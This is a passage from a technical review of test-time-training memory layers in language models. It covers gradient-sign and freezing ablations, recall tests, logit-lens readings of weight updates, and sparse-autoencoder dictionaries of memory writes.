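| Gradient sign reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Without writes, perplexity rises by a factor of 4.2 in the smaller model and 4.5 in the larger one. A large increase is expected because TTT layers replace attention in these models, so switching off writes removes the main way earlier text can influence a prediction. The increase would probably be smaller in a LaCT model, where sliding-window attention would still supply the recent tokens.

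Reversing the sign of each step multiplies perplexity by 203 and 135, so a wrongly written memory is far worse than an unwritten one. This differs from giving the model −ΔW because the errors grow from one write to the next. Under the plain delta rule, a normal step multiplies the remaining error at a key by 1 − η‖k‖², while a reversed step multiplies it by 1 + η‖k‖². TTT-Linear's normalisation changes the exact factor, but the reversed steps still push the memory away from its targets.

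Neither condition isolates the effect of the text's content. A zero ΔW lacks both what the model would have stored from this text and whatever all memory differences have in common, such as a typical size that the later layers adapted to during training. Giving the model fast weights written from a different book could separate the two, but Hu's experiments do not include that control.

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes a comparison for models that combine a memory with a window of ordinary attention. The model answers the same questions under three conditions: with frozen weights and the whole document, with frozen weights and only the last part of the document, and with only that last part but weights updated on the whole document. If accuracy were 90%, 40% and 60% respectively, the updated weights would have recovered 20 of the 50 points lost by giving the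 model only the last part. The comparison measures how much useful information ΔW carries, regardless of how that information is encoded.

### Taking the prediction out of the update

Freezing removes all of ΔW. Hu also removed one part of it, the subtraction that distinguishes the delta rule from simple addition. Removing this subtraction in TTT-Linear takes some care because of the normalisation described in the previous section.

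Let z be the memory's raw answer to a key. The normalisation, called LayerNorm, subtracts the average of z's entries and divides by their spread s, which gives ẑ. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned offset β, which gives y = γẑ + β. The loss compares y with the target r = v − k. Backpropagating the error to z gives

g = (1/s) P[γ(y − r)] = (1/s) P[γy] − (1/s) P[γr]

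where P removes a vector's average and its component along ẑ. (A tiny constant in the code, which prevents division by zero, makes this very slightly inexact.) The gradient thus splits into a part that comes from the memory's prediction and a part that comes from the target.

If all the gains are equal and the offset is zero, γy is a multiple of ẑ, and P removes it entirely. The released code begins outer training in this state, so the write initially contains practically no explicit subtraction of the memory's prediction, although the squared-error loss might suggest otherwise. Training can restore the subtraction by making the gains unequal, but only some unequal gains have this effect. In an example of Hu's, ẑ is (1, −1, 1, −1). Squared gains of (1, 1, 2, 2) leave a prediction part of (−½, ½, ½, −½), while squared gains of (1, 2, 1, 2), which vary just as much, leave nothing.

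The size of the prediction part therefore has to be measured on real text. Its length averaged 0.27 times the full gradient's length in the smaller TTT-Linear model, 0.25 times in the larger one and 0.32 times in a 760-million-parameter TTT-MLP. These ratios are not shares of a total, because vectors can partly cancel when added.

Removing this part from every write raised perplexity by 2.9% in the smaller linear model and 3.0% in the larger. Rescaling the rest to the original length barely helped, so smaller writes do not fully explain the increase. The increase is small compared with the fourfold rise from freezing, but that may not mean these memories hardly correct errors.

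That conclusion doesn't follow from the mathematics. With equal gains and no offset, the target part is the whole gradient, so removing the prediction part would change nothing and the layer would still reduce a squared error. The target part depends on the memory's current answer through P and s, and it shrinks to zero once that answer points along the target. Hu's intervention removes an identifiable term from the update but leaves the correction made through the target part.

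Hu notes that the evaluation used one book, which may have been in the models' training data, and included no test in which a fact changes. Facts rarely change within a novel, and an average over 100,000 tokens would hide a large effect on the few predictions that depend on a changed fact. Removing the prediction did little harm or even helped near the start of each window, and generally did more harm later on, so the harm might be greater in windows longer than 2,048 tokens.

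Hu's evidence on revision comes from a simulation with a plain 128-dimensional matrix memory. The memory starts empty, then stores an old value followed by a new one, each under a slightly noisy copy of the same key. The score is the answer's cosine similarity to the new value minus its cosine similarity to the old one. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. With a step size of 1 and identical keys, the delta rule scored 0.999. It scored 0.74 at a noise level of 0.05, where the two noisy keys have a cosine similarity of about 0.76, and only 0.13 at a noise level of 0.2. Additive writes scored about zero throughout.

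Overwriting works to the extent that both mentions of a fact produce the same key. "The registry code of Korvustre Wharf is GC-483" and a later "the wharf's code has since changed" may well produce different keys, and traces of the old code would then remain even with a step size of 1.

### Retraining with the gradient reversed

Hu reversed the gradient in finished models. Liu and colleagues reversed it from the start of outer training, so the slow weights could adapt, and got a very different result. They used a 760-million-parameter LaCT language model, a smaller LaCT model that predicts how a scene looks from a new camera position, and ViTTT, an image classifier with test-time-trained layers.

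| Model | Text: perplexity (lower is better) | New views: image quality in decibels (higher is better) | Image classification: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys used as queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Gradient ascent increases the inner loss with every write. Liu and colleagues reason that a layer that works by fitting values to keys should suffer badly from this, but none of the three models did. They report one result per variant and no spread across training runs, so the small differences in the table are best treated as ties.

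Hu's reply relies on the sign symmetry from the previous section, which would let a working key-value memory pass the same test. For example, the first section's pair, key (1, 0) and value (3, −1), can be stored in an empty matrix with the dot-product loss and a step size of ¼. Descent puts (0.75, −0.25) in the first column, and ascent puts (−0.75, 0.25) there. If training also flips the sign of the slow matrix that reads the memory, the ascent model behaves exactly like the descent model, and its memory holds the same pairs with their values negated.

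The proof for deeper memories uses the same idea. The ascent model starts with last-layer weights W and the descent model with −W, and their hidden layers are identical. Under a dot-product loss, the last layer's gradient doesn't depend on its own weights, so opposite steps keep the two last layers negatives of each other. The gradient that reaches the hidden layers contains the last-layer weights as a factor, so it has opposite signs in the two models. Since one model ascends its gradient and the other descends, both make the same hidden-layer update, and those layers stay identical. By induction, this holds after any number of writes. Momentum that starts from zero preserves the relation, and so does Muon, because negating a matrix negates its orthogonalised form.

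Liu and colleagues themselves explain the ascent result by saying that the slow weights absorb the sign. The disagreement is over what the result implies. Since a key-value store and a mixing layer could both absorb the sign, equal performance after retraining doesn't favour either account. Hu's proposition shows that a mirror-image model exists, but not that two separate training runs would find mirror-image solutions. In the ViTTT code that Hu inspected, the ascent option reverses the updates of one branch of the layer and leaves a second, convolutional branch unchanged, so the compensating sign flip applies only to the first branch.

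With a squared-error loss the symmetry breaks down. A step of ascent on a matrix memory gives

W_new = W − η v kᵀ + η (Wk) kᵀ

The middle term still stores the value, but negated. The last term amplifies what the memory already returns for the key, whereas the delta rule would subtract it. Hu trained a small classifier with each sign to compare their accuracy. In every episode, the model saw 12 labelled examples from eight classes, wrote them into fast weights that began at zero, and classified a new example. Over three training runs, accuracy averaged 79.5% with descent and 70.4% with ascent, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The memory therefore stored enough to be useful even with its correction term reversed. These results come from one configuration of a very small model, so they are weak evidence of how a full-size TTT-Linear or Titans model would perform with ascent.

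### More writing, and reading with the wrong vector

Liu and colleagues also took finished models and ran additional inner steps on each write at inference. The inner loss usually fell, but performance got steadily worse on both text and new views. They argue that if ΔW were a store, making it more accurate should help or at least do no harm.

But a finished model has learned to work with the number of steps used in training. In the first section's example, a single step stored half of the value. Three more steps would raise that to about 94%, nearly double what the later layers were trained to use. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the decline to a mismatch between training and use. LaCT poses a further difficulty because its dot-product loss contains no prediction error, so a lower inner loss need not mean a more accurate record.

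Extra gradient steps can help when the outer loop trains with them. In *GradMem*, Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to write lists of key-value pairs, with two characters in each key and value, into a small set of memory vectors, then removed the list and asked for individual values. They trained the model by backpropagating through these write steps, and the memory held more pairs as the number of steps rose. Unlike updates to a memory network, these steps changed vectors placed in front of the question and left all the network's weights unchanged. The experiment still weakens the general claim that better fitting does not lead to better performance.

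*Titans Revisited* reports a related failure. The researchers froze a trained Transformer and updated only its memory network on news articles, using the key-value loss. Accuracy stayed the same to about the third decimal place for 50 passes over the data, then slowly declined. The researchers suggest that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. This experiment is far from normal use, where the memory reads one text and resets, but it shows that fast weights can change a great deal without improving the model's predictions. The size of ΔW is therefore a poor guide to how much usable information it holds.

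Replacing queries with keys slightly improved perplexity, to 16.18, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the memory works as a lookup table. To complete "the registry code of Korvustre Wharf is", a model has to produce a query that matches the key it stored at "GC-483". In ordinary attention, separate query and key vectors make that possible. If each token uses the same vector for both, the memory returns the values of earlier tokens that resemble the current one, which is a more limited kind of lookup.

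Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that the hidden layers change between writing and reading, so the same vector produces different features each time. They do not report the substitution in a model with fixed hidden layers, where that explanation would not apply.

However, the three measures used here (perplexity on books, image quality and classification accuracy) rarely depend on recalling one exact item. The two versions of E²-TTT in the previous section predicted ordinary text about equally well but differed enormously at finding a hidden item. Similarly, a LaCT model that uses keys as queries might have lost its ability to recall registry codes without any visible change in perplexity. A recall test on the same models would show whether this happened.

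Liu and colleagues' last argument comes from a plot of queries and keys from the new-view model. The queries and keys form separate clusters, and they conclude that the memory receives inputs at reading time unlike those it was trained on. This separation does no harm in a single-matrix memory, because only the dot product matters. For example, the keys (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) lie far from the query (1, 0, 0), but their dot products with it are 1 and 0, so the query still matches the first key and not the second. The concern is more serious in a memory with hidden layers, because nothing in the inner loss controls how those layers respond to unfamiliar inputs. When studying ΔW, it is therefore better to probe the memory with queries that the model actually produces, since stored keys may produce outputs that the model never receives.

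In the paper, Liu and colleagues call their findings "fundamentally incompatible" with memorisation. In their lay summary for the conference, they say only that the temporary-memory picture they tested is "incomplete", which fits the evidence better.

### Getting a stored item back

Recall tests measure retrieval more directly than perplexity does. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the experimenter hides one item in a long distractor text and later asks for it. Behrouz and colleagues ran three versions of this test on a Titans model that has a memory network but no attention. In texts of 16,000 tokens, the model retrieved the item in 96.2%, 80.2% and 80.6% of cases. Without attention, the model cannot access earlier tokens directly, and its short convolutions only pass information between neighbouring tokens, so the item must have reached the answer through the fast weights or the momentum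 buffer used to update them.

This is the best evidence that a memory difference can hold something retrievable, but it doesn't extend to every design. A TTT model scored 88.4%, 4.4% and 0% on the same three tests, down from 98.4%, 60.2% and 78.8% at 2,000 tokens, so the items became unrecoverable as the text grew. A successful needle test also doesn't show that the memory keeps every pair it writes. Kuratov and colleagues' lists would be a more demanding test because every pair in them matters equally.

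Behrouz and colleagues also changed the Titans memory one component at a time. The attention-free model scored 92.7% on a long-context benchmark. It scored 85.6% without forgetting, 87.1% without momentum, and 85.3% with a single matrix in place of the deeper network. Perplexity worsened in each case, from 27.0 to between 28.5 and 29.0. The mechanisms that make ΔW hard to decompose therefore improve performance in this design. However, *Titans Revisited* points out that the original experiments never isolated the contribution of test-time updates. They compare different ways of writing to the memory but include no run with writing switched off.

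The reimplementation comes closer to an intervention by removing the memory module. On a film-recommendation task, adding memory and a few fixed learned tokens to an attention-only version raised mean reciprocal rank from 0.34 to 0.44. This score is 1 when the right film always comes first and ½ when it always comes second. On filling in masked words in news articles, removing the memory lowered accuracy from 5.5% to 5.2%. Both tasks split the input into short chunks and limited attention to one chunk at a time, and the memory made up for some of the lost context. This kind of comparison measures the effect of the whole module, including whatever its starting weights contribute before any text arrives.

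In a small experiment in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) found a gap between storing facts and recalling them. They wrote 10, 25 or 50 facts into a Titans model with 128-dimensional vectors. They counted the facts as memorised when the training loss converged, and by that measure the model memorised all of them. It was right between 0% and 40% of the time when completing a fact freely, depending on the number of facts, and between 45% and 85% of the time when given a choice of answers.

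Zahn and Chana promote a competing system, which keeps facts in an external database and scored 100% on all of these measures, so they had little reason to tune Titans for the comparison. They attribute the failures to interference between facts that share the same weights, but their data fit equally well with the questions having produced queries that didn't match the stored keys. A converged loss doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but looking up each fact with its own stored key would. That lookup would still fail if the cause was interference, but not if it was mismatched queries.

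Guessing explains part of the higher scores on multiple choice. The scores may also reflect traces that are too weak to produce an answer but strong enough to influence a choice among several. A method that reads the weights directly might still find these traces.

### Updating only the last layer

Whether ΔW is readable depends partly on which weights the inner loop may change. Liu and colleagues simplified the LaCT design one step at a time, and the version that updates only its last layer performed best. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

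| Change to LaCT | Perplexity | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.43 | |
| Update only the last layer | 15.93 | −0.50 |
| Stop rescaling the weights | 16.31 | −0.12 |
| Replace the network with a single matrix | 16.23 | −0.20 |
| Remove the learned step size for each token | 16.12 | −0.31 |
| Drop momentum | 15.97 | −0.46 |
| Drop Muon, leaving plain linear attention | 16.80 | +0.37 |

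Plain linear attention is 0.37 points worse than the original LaCT. Liu and colleagues give the gap as 0.87 in their introduction, but they measure it from the last-layer-only model. Nearly all of that 0.87-point drop comes in the final step, where removing Muon worsens the result by 0.83 points.

Besides putting the whole effect of a text into one sum, fixed hidden layers would make ΔW easier to interpret. Each column of the last-layer matrix belongs to one hidden feature, and if the hidden layers never change, that feature responds to the same inputs throughout every document. A researcher could work out what the feature responds to once, apply the result to every ΔW, and compare the memory differences of two texts column by column. When the hidden layers also learn, a column may stand for something slightly different at the end of a novel than at the beginning.

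There is also less to read in the LaCT model that Cai and colleagues trained, because one context would change about 14 million numbers, a third as many.

Removing an item is also simpler with fixed features and a dot-product loss, because writes add up, as in linear attention. Subtracting the wharf sentence's contribution from a layer would give the same weights as rerunning the layer without the sentence, provided that the layer's other inputs stayed the same. In a deep model, those inputs would change somewhat, because the outputs of earlier memory layers feed the later ones.

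The last-layer-only model still rescales its weights and uses Muon, so its weight change can't be split exactly into contributions from each token. Removing both would allow that split, but Liu and colleagues did not train a model that removes both and keeps its hidden layers. The closest model in their series is plain linear attention, which was the worst predictor of the seven.

Designers have their own reasons to stop updating the hidden layers. Doing so raised the memory layer's speed from 4.3 to 10.6 million tokens per second. It also gave the best results on new views and image classification, though by tiny margins.

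Holding the hidden layers fixed at inference might not suit every memory. Titans models predicted text better with each added memory layer, up to the four that Behrouz and colleagues tried. Every layer kept learning at inference in those tests, so the improvement could come from the richer features of a deeper network or from updating those features. Training a deep Titans memory with its hidden layers held fixed at inference would show which of the two explains the improvement. Liu and colleagues expect their findings to extend to Titans but have not tested them there.

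## Translating a weight difference into predicted words

In the memory layers described so far, even an exactly recovered value would be a list of numbers with no obvious meaning. Some newer designs place the fast weights inside an ordinary Transformer block, whose output is added directly to the running total from which the model predicts the next word. Multiplying ΔW by the model's word vectors then gives a rough estimate of how a text has changed the score of every word in the vocabulary.

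### An ordinary block as memory

A Transformer carries a vector for each token through the network, and every block adds its output to this vector. After the last block, the model normalises the vector and takes its dot product with a vector E_w for each word w (strictly, each token in the vocabulary). This dot product is the word's logit.

Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward network, or MLP. In most current models, the MLP expands its input h into a longer list of neuron activations:

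Z = φ(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h)

Here φ is a smooth activation function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A final matrix, the down-projection W_down, converts Z into the MLP's output.

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, turned the down-projection into the fast weights and kept the other two matrices fixed. The activations Z act as keys when the memory writes and as queries when it reads. The loss is the negative dot product, as in LaCT, but there is no momentum, Muon or rescaling, so

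ΔW = η Σ_t V_t Z_tᵀ

V_t is the value for token t, and the sum runs over every token in the completed chunks. The starting weights W_0 are the down-projection from ordinary training. This setup combines fixed nonlinear features with writes that add together, a combination missing from Liu and colleagues' series of simplified LaCT models.

### The change in a word's score

At a later position n, the memory adds ΔW Z_n to the MLP's output. If this addition reached the end of the network unchanged, the logit of word w would change by

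Δℓ_n[w] = E_wᵀ ΔW Z_n

Replacing ΔW with its sum gives a term E_wᵀ V_t Z_tᵀ Z_n for each past token. Both E_wᵀ V_t and Z_tᵀ Z_n are single numbers, so

Δℓ_n[w] = Σ_t η (E_w·V_t)(Z_t·Z_n)

The first dot product measures how much the stored value points towards the word. The second measures how similar the neuron activations at the past token are to those at the current one. A similar formula holds for recurrent models with a matrix state.

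Suppose the model has read "The registry code of Korvustre Wharf is GC-483" and reaches "is" again when the sentence is repeated. Let η be 0.1, let the value from the first "is" have a dot product of 2 with the vector for "GC", and let the activations at the two occurrences of "is" have a dot product of 5. This past token raises the logit of "GC" by 0.1 × 2 × 5 = 1.0, which multiplies the odds of "GC" by about 2.7 and would raise a probability of 5% to about 12.5%. Another sentence, such as "the harbour master is away", might contribute 0.1 × (−0.5) × 4 = −0.2, for a total of 0.8. The rest of the code needs further terms because "GC-483" spans several tokens.

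Feng and colleagues use the formula to argue that the value should describe the next token. Their theorem covers a single block and a text in which token v follows token k, and k later appears again. If the value is the embedding (word vector) of the next token, the expected logit of v rises by at least η c² a. Here c is a lower bound on the length of an embedding, and a is the average match between the activations at the two occurrences of k. The expected logit of every other token changes by at most η ε a, where ε is the largest overlap between two different embeddings. If the value is the embedding of the current token instead, the expected logit of v rises by at most η ε a.

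The theorem assumes that different embeddings are nearly at right angles, that a is positive, and that all other past tokens contribute zero on average. The last assumption leaves out interference, which is the main difficulty in reading a memory that stores many tokens. If 4,000 other tokens each contributed 0.02 logits with a random sign, their total would average zero over many texts. In any single text, though, it would typically be about 1.3 logits in either direction, which is more than the 1.0 from the relevant token.

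Feng and colleagues' experiments measured accuracy, so they do not check the formula. They gave Qwen3-4B about 35 billion tokens of further training, with and without the writes, and scored both versions on RULER, a set of long-text tests that mostly require recall. The writes raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% on texts of 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. This model still has full attention, which can look up any earlier token directly, so its answers may not have come from ΔW. A 4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with sliding-window attention gives better evidence, because each of its layers can look back only a limited distance. The writes raised its RULER score at 8,000 tokens from 9.9% to 26.8%.

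The direct effect on logits may also be small. When evaluating Qwen3-4B, Feng and colleagues limited the norm (overall size) of each chunk's update to 0.00001. With chunks of 1,024 tokens, a text of 131,072 tokens produces 128 updates, so the norm of their sum cannot exceed 0.00128. For a step size of 1, changing a logit by one would then require the product of the lengths of E_w and Z_n to be at least 780. Unless the activations are very large, most of the benefit must come from how later layers process a small change. The limit also gives every update that would exceed it the same norm in ΔW, regardless of what the chunk contains.

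### What each choice of value leaves in ΔW

The implementation computes each value by taking a learned mix of the embeddings in a five-token window and multiplying it by a learned matrix, instead of using the next token's embedding as the value. Anyone who knows the slow weights can still calculate what each vocabulary item would contribute at each position in the window. This offers a way around the problem that many different sets of keys and values produce the same ΔW, because the values must come from a known list.

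A researcher could take one column of ΔW, which belongs to one neuron, and search for the few vocabulary items whose vectors best reproduce it. The search would return words that appeared near the tokens that activated that neuron, but it would probably fail for neurons that are active on most tokens. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Feng and colleagues trained, the search would have to choose among 32,000 items using vectors of 2,048 numbers. No published study appears to have tried this method.

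Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, replaced the mix of embeddings with the model's hidden state at the next position, h_(t+1). They took this state from the input to the same MLP and multiplied it by a learned matrix. The state reflects the next token and what attention has gathered about it, so the value at the token before "GC" could carry information about the wharf as well as the letters. This value is also harder to translate, because h_(t+1) varies with context and there is no fixed list of candidates.

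Ouyang and colleagues compared the two choices on four models, with average RULER accuracy over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 55.8% | 70.6% | 81.9% | 68.6% |
| Further training, no writes | 49.9% | 62.9% | 77.7% | 68.9% |
| In-Place TTT | 51.8% | 62.2% | 77.3% | 66.9% |
| Next hidden state | 59.7% | 73.6% | 86.0% | 71.4% |

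In-Place TTT does worse here than in its original tests, but this comparison may not reproduce the method faithfully. Ouyang and colleagues describe its value as a mix of neighbouring hidden states, whereas Feng and colleagues mix token embeddings. The further training was also much shorter, at 0.1 to 2 billion tokens. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B that varied only the value, using the next hidden state beat three mixtures of neighbouring states by about five to nine points or more at each length.

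The two methods also write differently at inference. Ouyang and colleagues train with the plain sum of products, but once the model has read a prompt they compute ΔW in a single step by ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights:

ΔW = R Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The columns of X are the activations Z_t. The columns of R are the errors r_t, each of which is a value minus what the original down-projection already returns. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the model adds η ΔW to its weights. A per-token formula survives in a modified form:

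Δℓ_n[w] = Σ_t η (E_w·r_t)(Z_tᵀ (X Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Z_n)

The inverse matrix depends on all the tokens in the fit, so deleting one sentence changes every other sentence's term. It also makes repetition harder to detect. If the same key of length 1 and the same error occur N times, the plain sum returns N times the error, while ridge regression returns N/(N + λ) times the error. With λ = 1, ten occurrences give less than twice the result of one.

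Without the inverse, average accuracy fell to 71.2% on Qwen3-4B and 12.6% on Llama. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to frequent or repeated keys dominating the write. Reading a plain sum raises a related problem, since its largest components may reflect activation patterns that most tokens share.

To save computation, the regression uses at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt. In a 32,000-token text, about three-quarters of the tokens therefore do not contribute directly to ΔW. Llama's accuracy at that length still rose by 7.5 points over the released model. Later hidden states may carry some of the earlier information, or the weight change may help the model use what attention retrieves. In either case, better recall is poor evidence that ΔW contains the recalled item.

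Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Select-TTT*, keep the value from In-Place TTT and change the strength of each chunk's write to suit the user's question. The method applies the model's output word vectors to the hidden states in a chunk and measures how much probability they give to the words of the question. It averages the best-scoring tenth of positions, then converts the chunk scores into multipliers that average 1 before a cap of 10. The result is

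ΔW = η Σ_i λ_i V_iᵀ Z_i

where V_i and Z_i hold the values and activations of chunk i, one token per row, and λ_i is now its multiplier. The same document produces a different ΔW for each question, so a strong component may indicate only that a passage resembled the question. Recording the multipliers would allow a researcher to undo the scaling chunk by chunk.

In a preliminary experiment, Wu and colleagues came close to testing the parts of ΔW separately. They used LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, with labels for the passages that contain the answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, uniform writes scored 33.6%, compared with 33.4% for the unmodified model. Strengthening only the writes from answer-bearing chunks raised accuracy to 37.8%, while strengthening the other writes lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%. The part of ΔW written from answer-bearing chunks therefore affects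 the answer, but the gain over uniform writes was only about 21 questions, and the experiment did not test what that part encodes.

The automatic multipliers reached 37.4%, nearly as high, even though the top-ranked chunk of 2,048 tokens contained answer text only 20% of the time. The cap may also have contributed to the gain. If nearly all the weight went to one of 56 chunks, the cap would cut the total amount written to about 18% of the uniform level, and writing less irrelevant text helps by itself. Assigning the same multipliers to random chunks would separate the effect of writing less from the effect of ranking the chunks.

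### Errors from the end of the network

All three methods determine each token's value inside the layer that stores it. MoNe, the add-on memory by Cho and colleagues, also keeps each layer's gradient within that layer. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* instead computes the next-token error at the end of the network and backpropagates it through the last quarter of the blocks to update their MLPs.

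As in the hidden layers of a memory network, the error signal at a block depends on the current weights above it. Attention also carries errors from later positions back to earlier ones. Each updated block changes the activations that the next one receives, so the effects on a word's score do not add up token by token, and there is no V_t to insert into the logit formula.

Some of the error signal may still be readable. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, showed that, if one ignores the final normalisation, the update direction at the top of a language model is

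E_target − Σ_k p_k E_k

where p_k is the probability the model gave to word k. The update adds the correct word's vector and subtracts the vectors of the words the model expected. Because each block adds to a running total, this vector also reaches earlier blocks directly, where it mixes with errors that have passed through other layers.

Katz and colleagues projected the error signals from 100 single-fact edits of GPT-2 and Llama 2 models onto the vocabulary. When they edited "Lionel Messi plays for" to continue with "Paris", "Paris" was recognisable in the signals at most layers, though less so in the earliest ones. End-to-end test-time training updates only late blocks, which should make stored words easier to recognise, but it averages the gradients of about 1,000 tokens at a time, which could obscure them. No published study appears to have applied the projection to the ΔW from this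 kind of training.

ΔW may contain few exact details. The end-to-end model has a sliding window of 8,000 tokens, which covers 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% of texts of 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. On the simplest hidden-item test, it found the item in 46%, 24%, 13% and 6% of cases, about as often as the item would fall inside the window. A model with the same window and no memory did equally well, and a LaCT model did slightly worse. Yet the end-to-end model predicted ordinary text better than either, so its ΔW helped it predict text without making the hidden items retrievable.

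### From a high-scoring word to a stored fact

The logit formula also assumes that nothing changes the memory's contribution before it reaches the output. The 36-layer Qwen3-4B that Wu and colleagues used has a memory in every sixth block, starting with the first, so 35 blocks follow the first memory and five follow the last. These later blocks can amplify, cancel or transform what a memory adds.

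Projecting an intermediate vector onto the vocabulary is a common technique called the logit lens, and its limitations apply here. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked word at a middle layer, and that information the model uses may never rank first. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the lens on a character-counting task to trace where the network suppresses the correct answer. According to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the lens has a well-documented weakness at middle layers, which researchers have tried to correct by learning a separate transformation for each layer.

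Such a correction may not be enough. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, extracted vectors that represent tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or past tense, and added them to the hidden states of six language models. Some vectors made the model perform the task with over 90% accuracy but projected to incoherent words. A simple correction for each layer closed only 1 of the 14 gaps between how well the vectors steered the model and how readable they were. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, but answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. The memory's contribution, ΔW Z_n, is also a vector added to the hidden state, so a memory in an early layer could strongly affect an answer even if its projection looks like noise.

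The other half of the formula, Z_t·Z_n, has no plain translation either, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things and one concept may be spread over many neurons. A researcher can avoid interpreting individual neurons by running a prompt such as "The registry code of Korvustre Wharf is" through the model, collecting Z_n at each memory, and ranking words by E_wᵀ ΔW Z_n. Repeating this with a ΔW from an unrelated document would show which words rank high whichever document the memory has read.

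Even a correct ranking may reveal only an association between a phrase and a word. Katz and colleagues tested the write that the In-Place TTT theorem assumes by adding η E_target Z_nᵀ to one down-projection in GPT-2 XL. Across 1,000 edits, it matched established editing methods at making the model give the new answer to the original prompt, but it did worse than one of them, ROME, on paraphrases and at leaving other prompts unaffected. Katz and colleagues warn that, in such results, a shifted output can be mistaken for an edited fact. If "GC" scores highly after one wording, the researcher should try a paraphrase and a question about another wharf before concluding that ΔW links the code to Korvustre Wharf.

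## Learned dictionaries of memory writes

Word vectors work as a ready-made list of parts only if the memory stores something close to word vectors. For other memories, researchers can try to learn the list from data. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each input as a weighted sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a dictionary that all inputs share. The limit on how many atoms can be active at once could rule out most of the alternative ways to split ΔW. So far, researchers have tried this and related methods on single-matrix memories, on the training gradients of a fine-tuned model and on the fixed weights of ordinary Transformers.

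### Atoms shaped like a write

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained such a dictionary for Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer whose memory in each head is one matrix S. Each token changes it by the delta rule with forgetting:

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − α_t S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

Here α_t is the fraction of the old memory that the layer keeps, and β_t is the step size. Young counts only the additive part, β_t v_t k_tᵀ, as the token's write.

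In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the main model in the study, S has 128 rows and 128 columns. A standard sparse autoencoder would treat it as a list of 16,384 numbers and learn atoms of the same size, each of which could blend many writes. Young instead required every atom to be an outer product, o_i r_iᵀ. Such an atom takes only 256 numbers and has the same form as a write, with r_i in the place of the key and o_i in the place of the value. Training minimises

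‖S_t − M − Σ_i c_i o_i r_iᵀ‖²

where M is the average memory and c_i is the coefficient that an encoder assigns to atom i. The sum includes only the 32 atoms with the largest coefficients, out of 2,048. A small extra term revives atoms that have stopped being used. The training data came from 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens, which give about five million matrices per head. Requiring outer products raised the reconstruction error by at most about 8% in layers 1 and 9, but by 75% in layer 17.

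This loss applies to the whole memory, so the 32 active atoms represent everything in it at that moment, old and new. The loss doesn't reward an atom for matching an individual write.

### Replacing a write with an atom

Young's main test checks whether an atom can substitute for a write. At a chosen position, the experimenter replaces the token's own write with the atom that has the largest coefficient, then continues the computation. The score is the KL divergence between the model's altered and original predictions, which is zero when they are identical. At the same position, one control deletes the write and another inserts a random atom with the same coefficient.

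In tests on one head in each of layers 1, 9 and 17, the learned atom gave predictions closer to the original than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The full order, with the learned atom best and the random atom worst, held at 89.5%. The other usable heads in layer 9 scored between 82.6% and 93.2%, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of head.

Doing better than deletion is a weak test, however. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the atom and 1.09 with deletion, so the atom removed roughly 60% of the damage. In layers 1 and 17 it removed less than a third. The large effect of deleting one write is also hard to reconcile with Young's report elsewhere that deleting a whole class of atoms wherever they occur raised the prediction loss by only 0.005 bits per token.

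The same test on other recurrent models gave mixed results. The last column gives the median cosine similarity between atoms in the better-aligned group and the writes at the positions where those atoms are active.

| Model | Positions | Atom closer than deletion | Alignment with writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4,851 | 92.4% | 0.262 (layer 9) |
| Mamba-2-370M | 2,500 | 88.1% | 0.058 |
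| DeltaNet-1.3B | 395 | 48.3% | 0.997 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 600 | 48% | 0.152 |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 6,591 | 45.3% | 0.180 |

Atoms fail the test when they match the writes almost perfectly and pass it when they barely match them, though the DeltaNet figure comes from only six atoms. Within Qwen3.5-0.8B, alignment with writes also did not clearly predict success. Young divides that model's atoms into "registers", which align with writes, and "bundles", which do not. Registers did better than deletion 91.4% of the time and bundles 89.0%, a difference that could be chance. Even atoms pointing slightly away from the write succeeded in 91.5% of cases.

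Success on this test therefore does not show that an atom has captured what the token wrote. More likely, the strongest atom resembles what already dominates the memory, and adding a little more of that disturbs the model less than adding nothing. Young ran a comparison that supports this explanation, using an ordinary autoencoder without outer-product atoms to reconstruct the memory in layer 9, then replacing the write with the largest singular direction of that reconstruction. This replacement did better than deletion at 91.4% of positions, compared with 91.3% for the learned atom. On Mamba-2, the outer-product dictionary did have an advantage, at 82.9% against 76.3% in an earlier run. Inserting the average write, scaled to the right size, would be a useful control.

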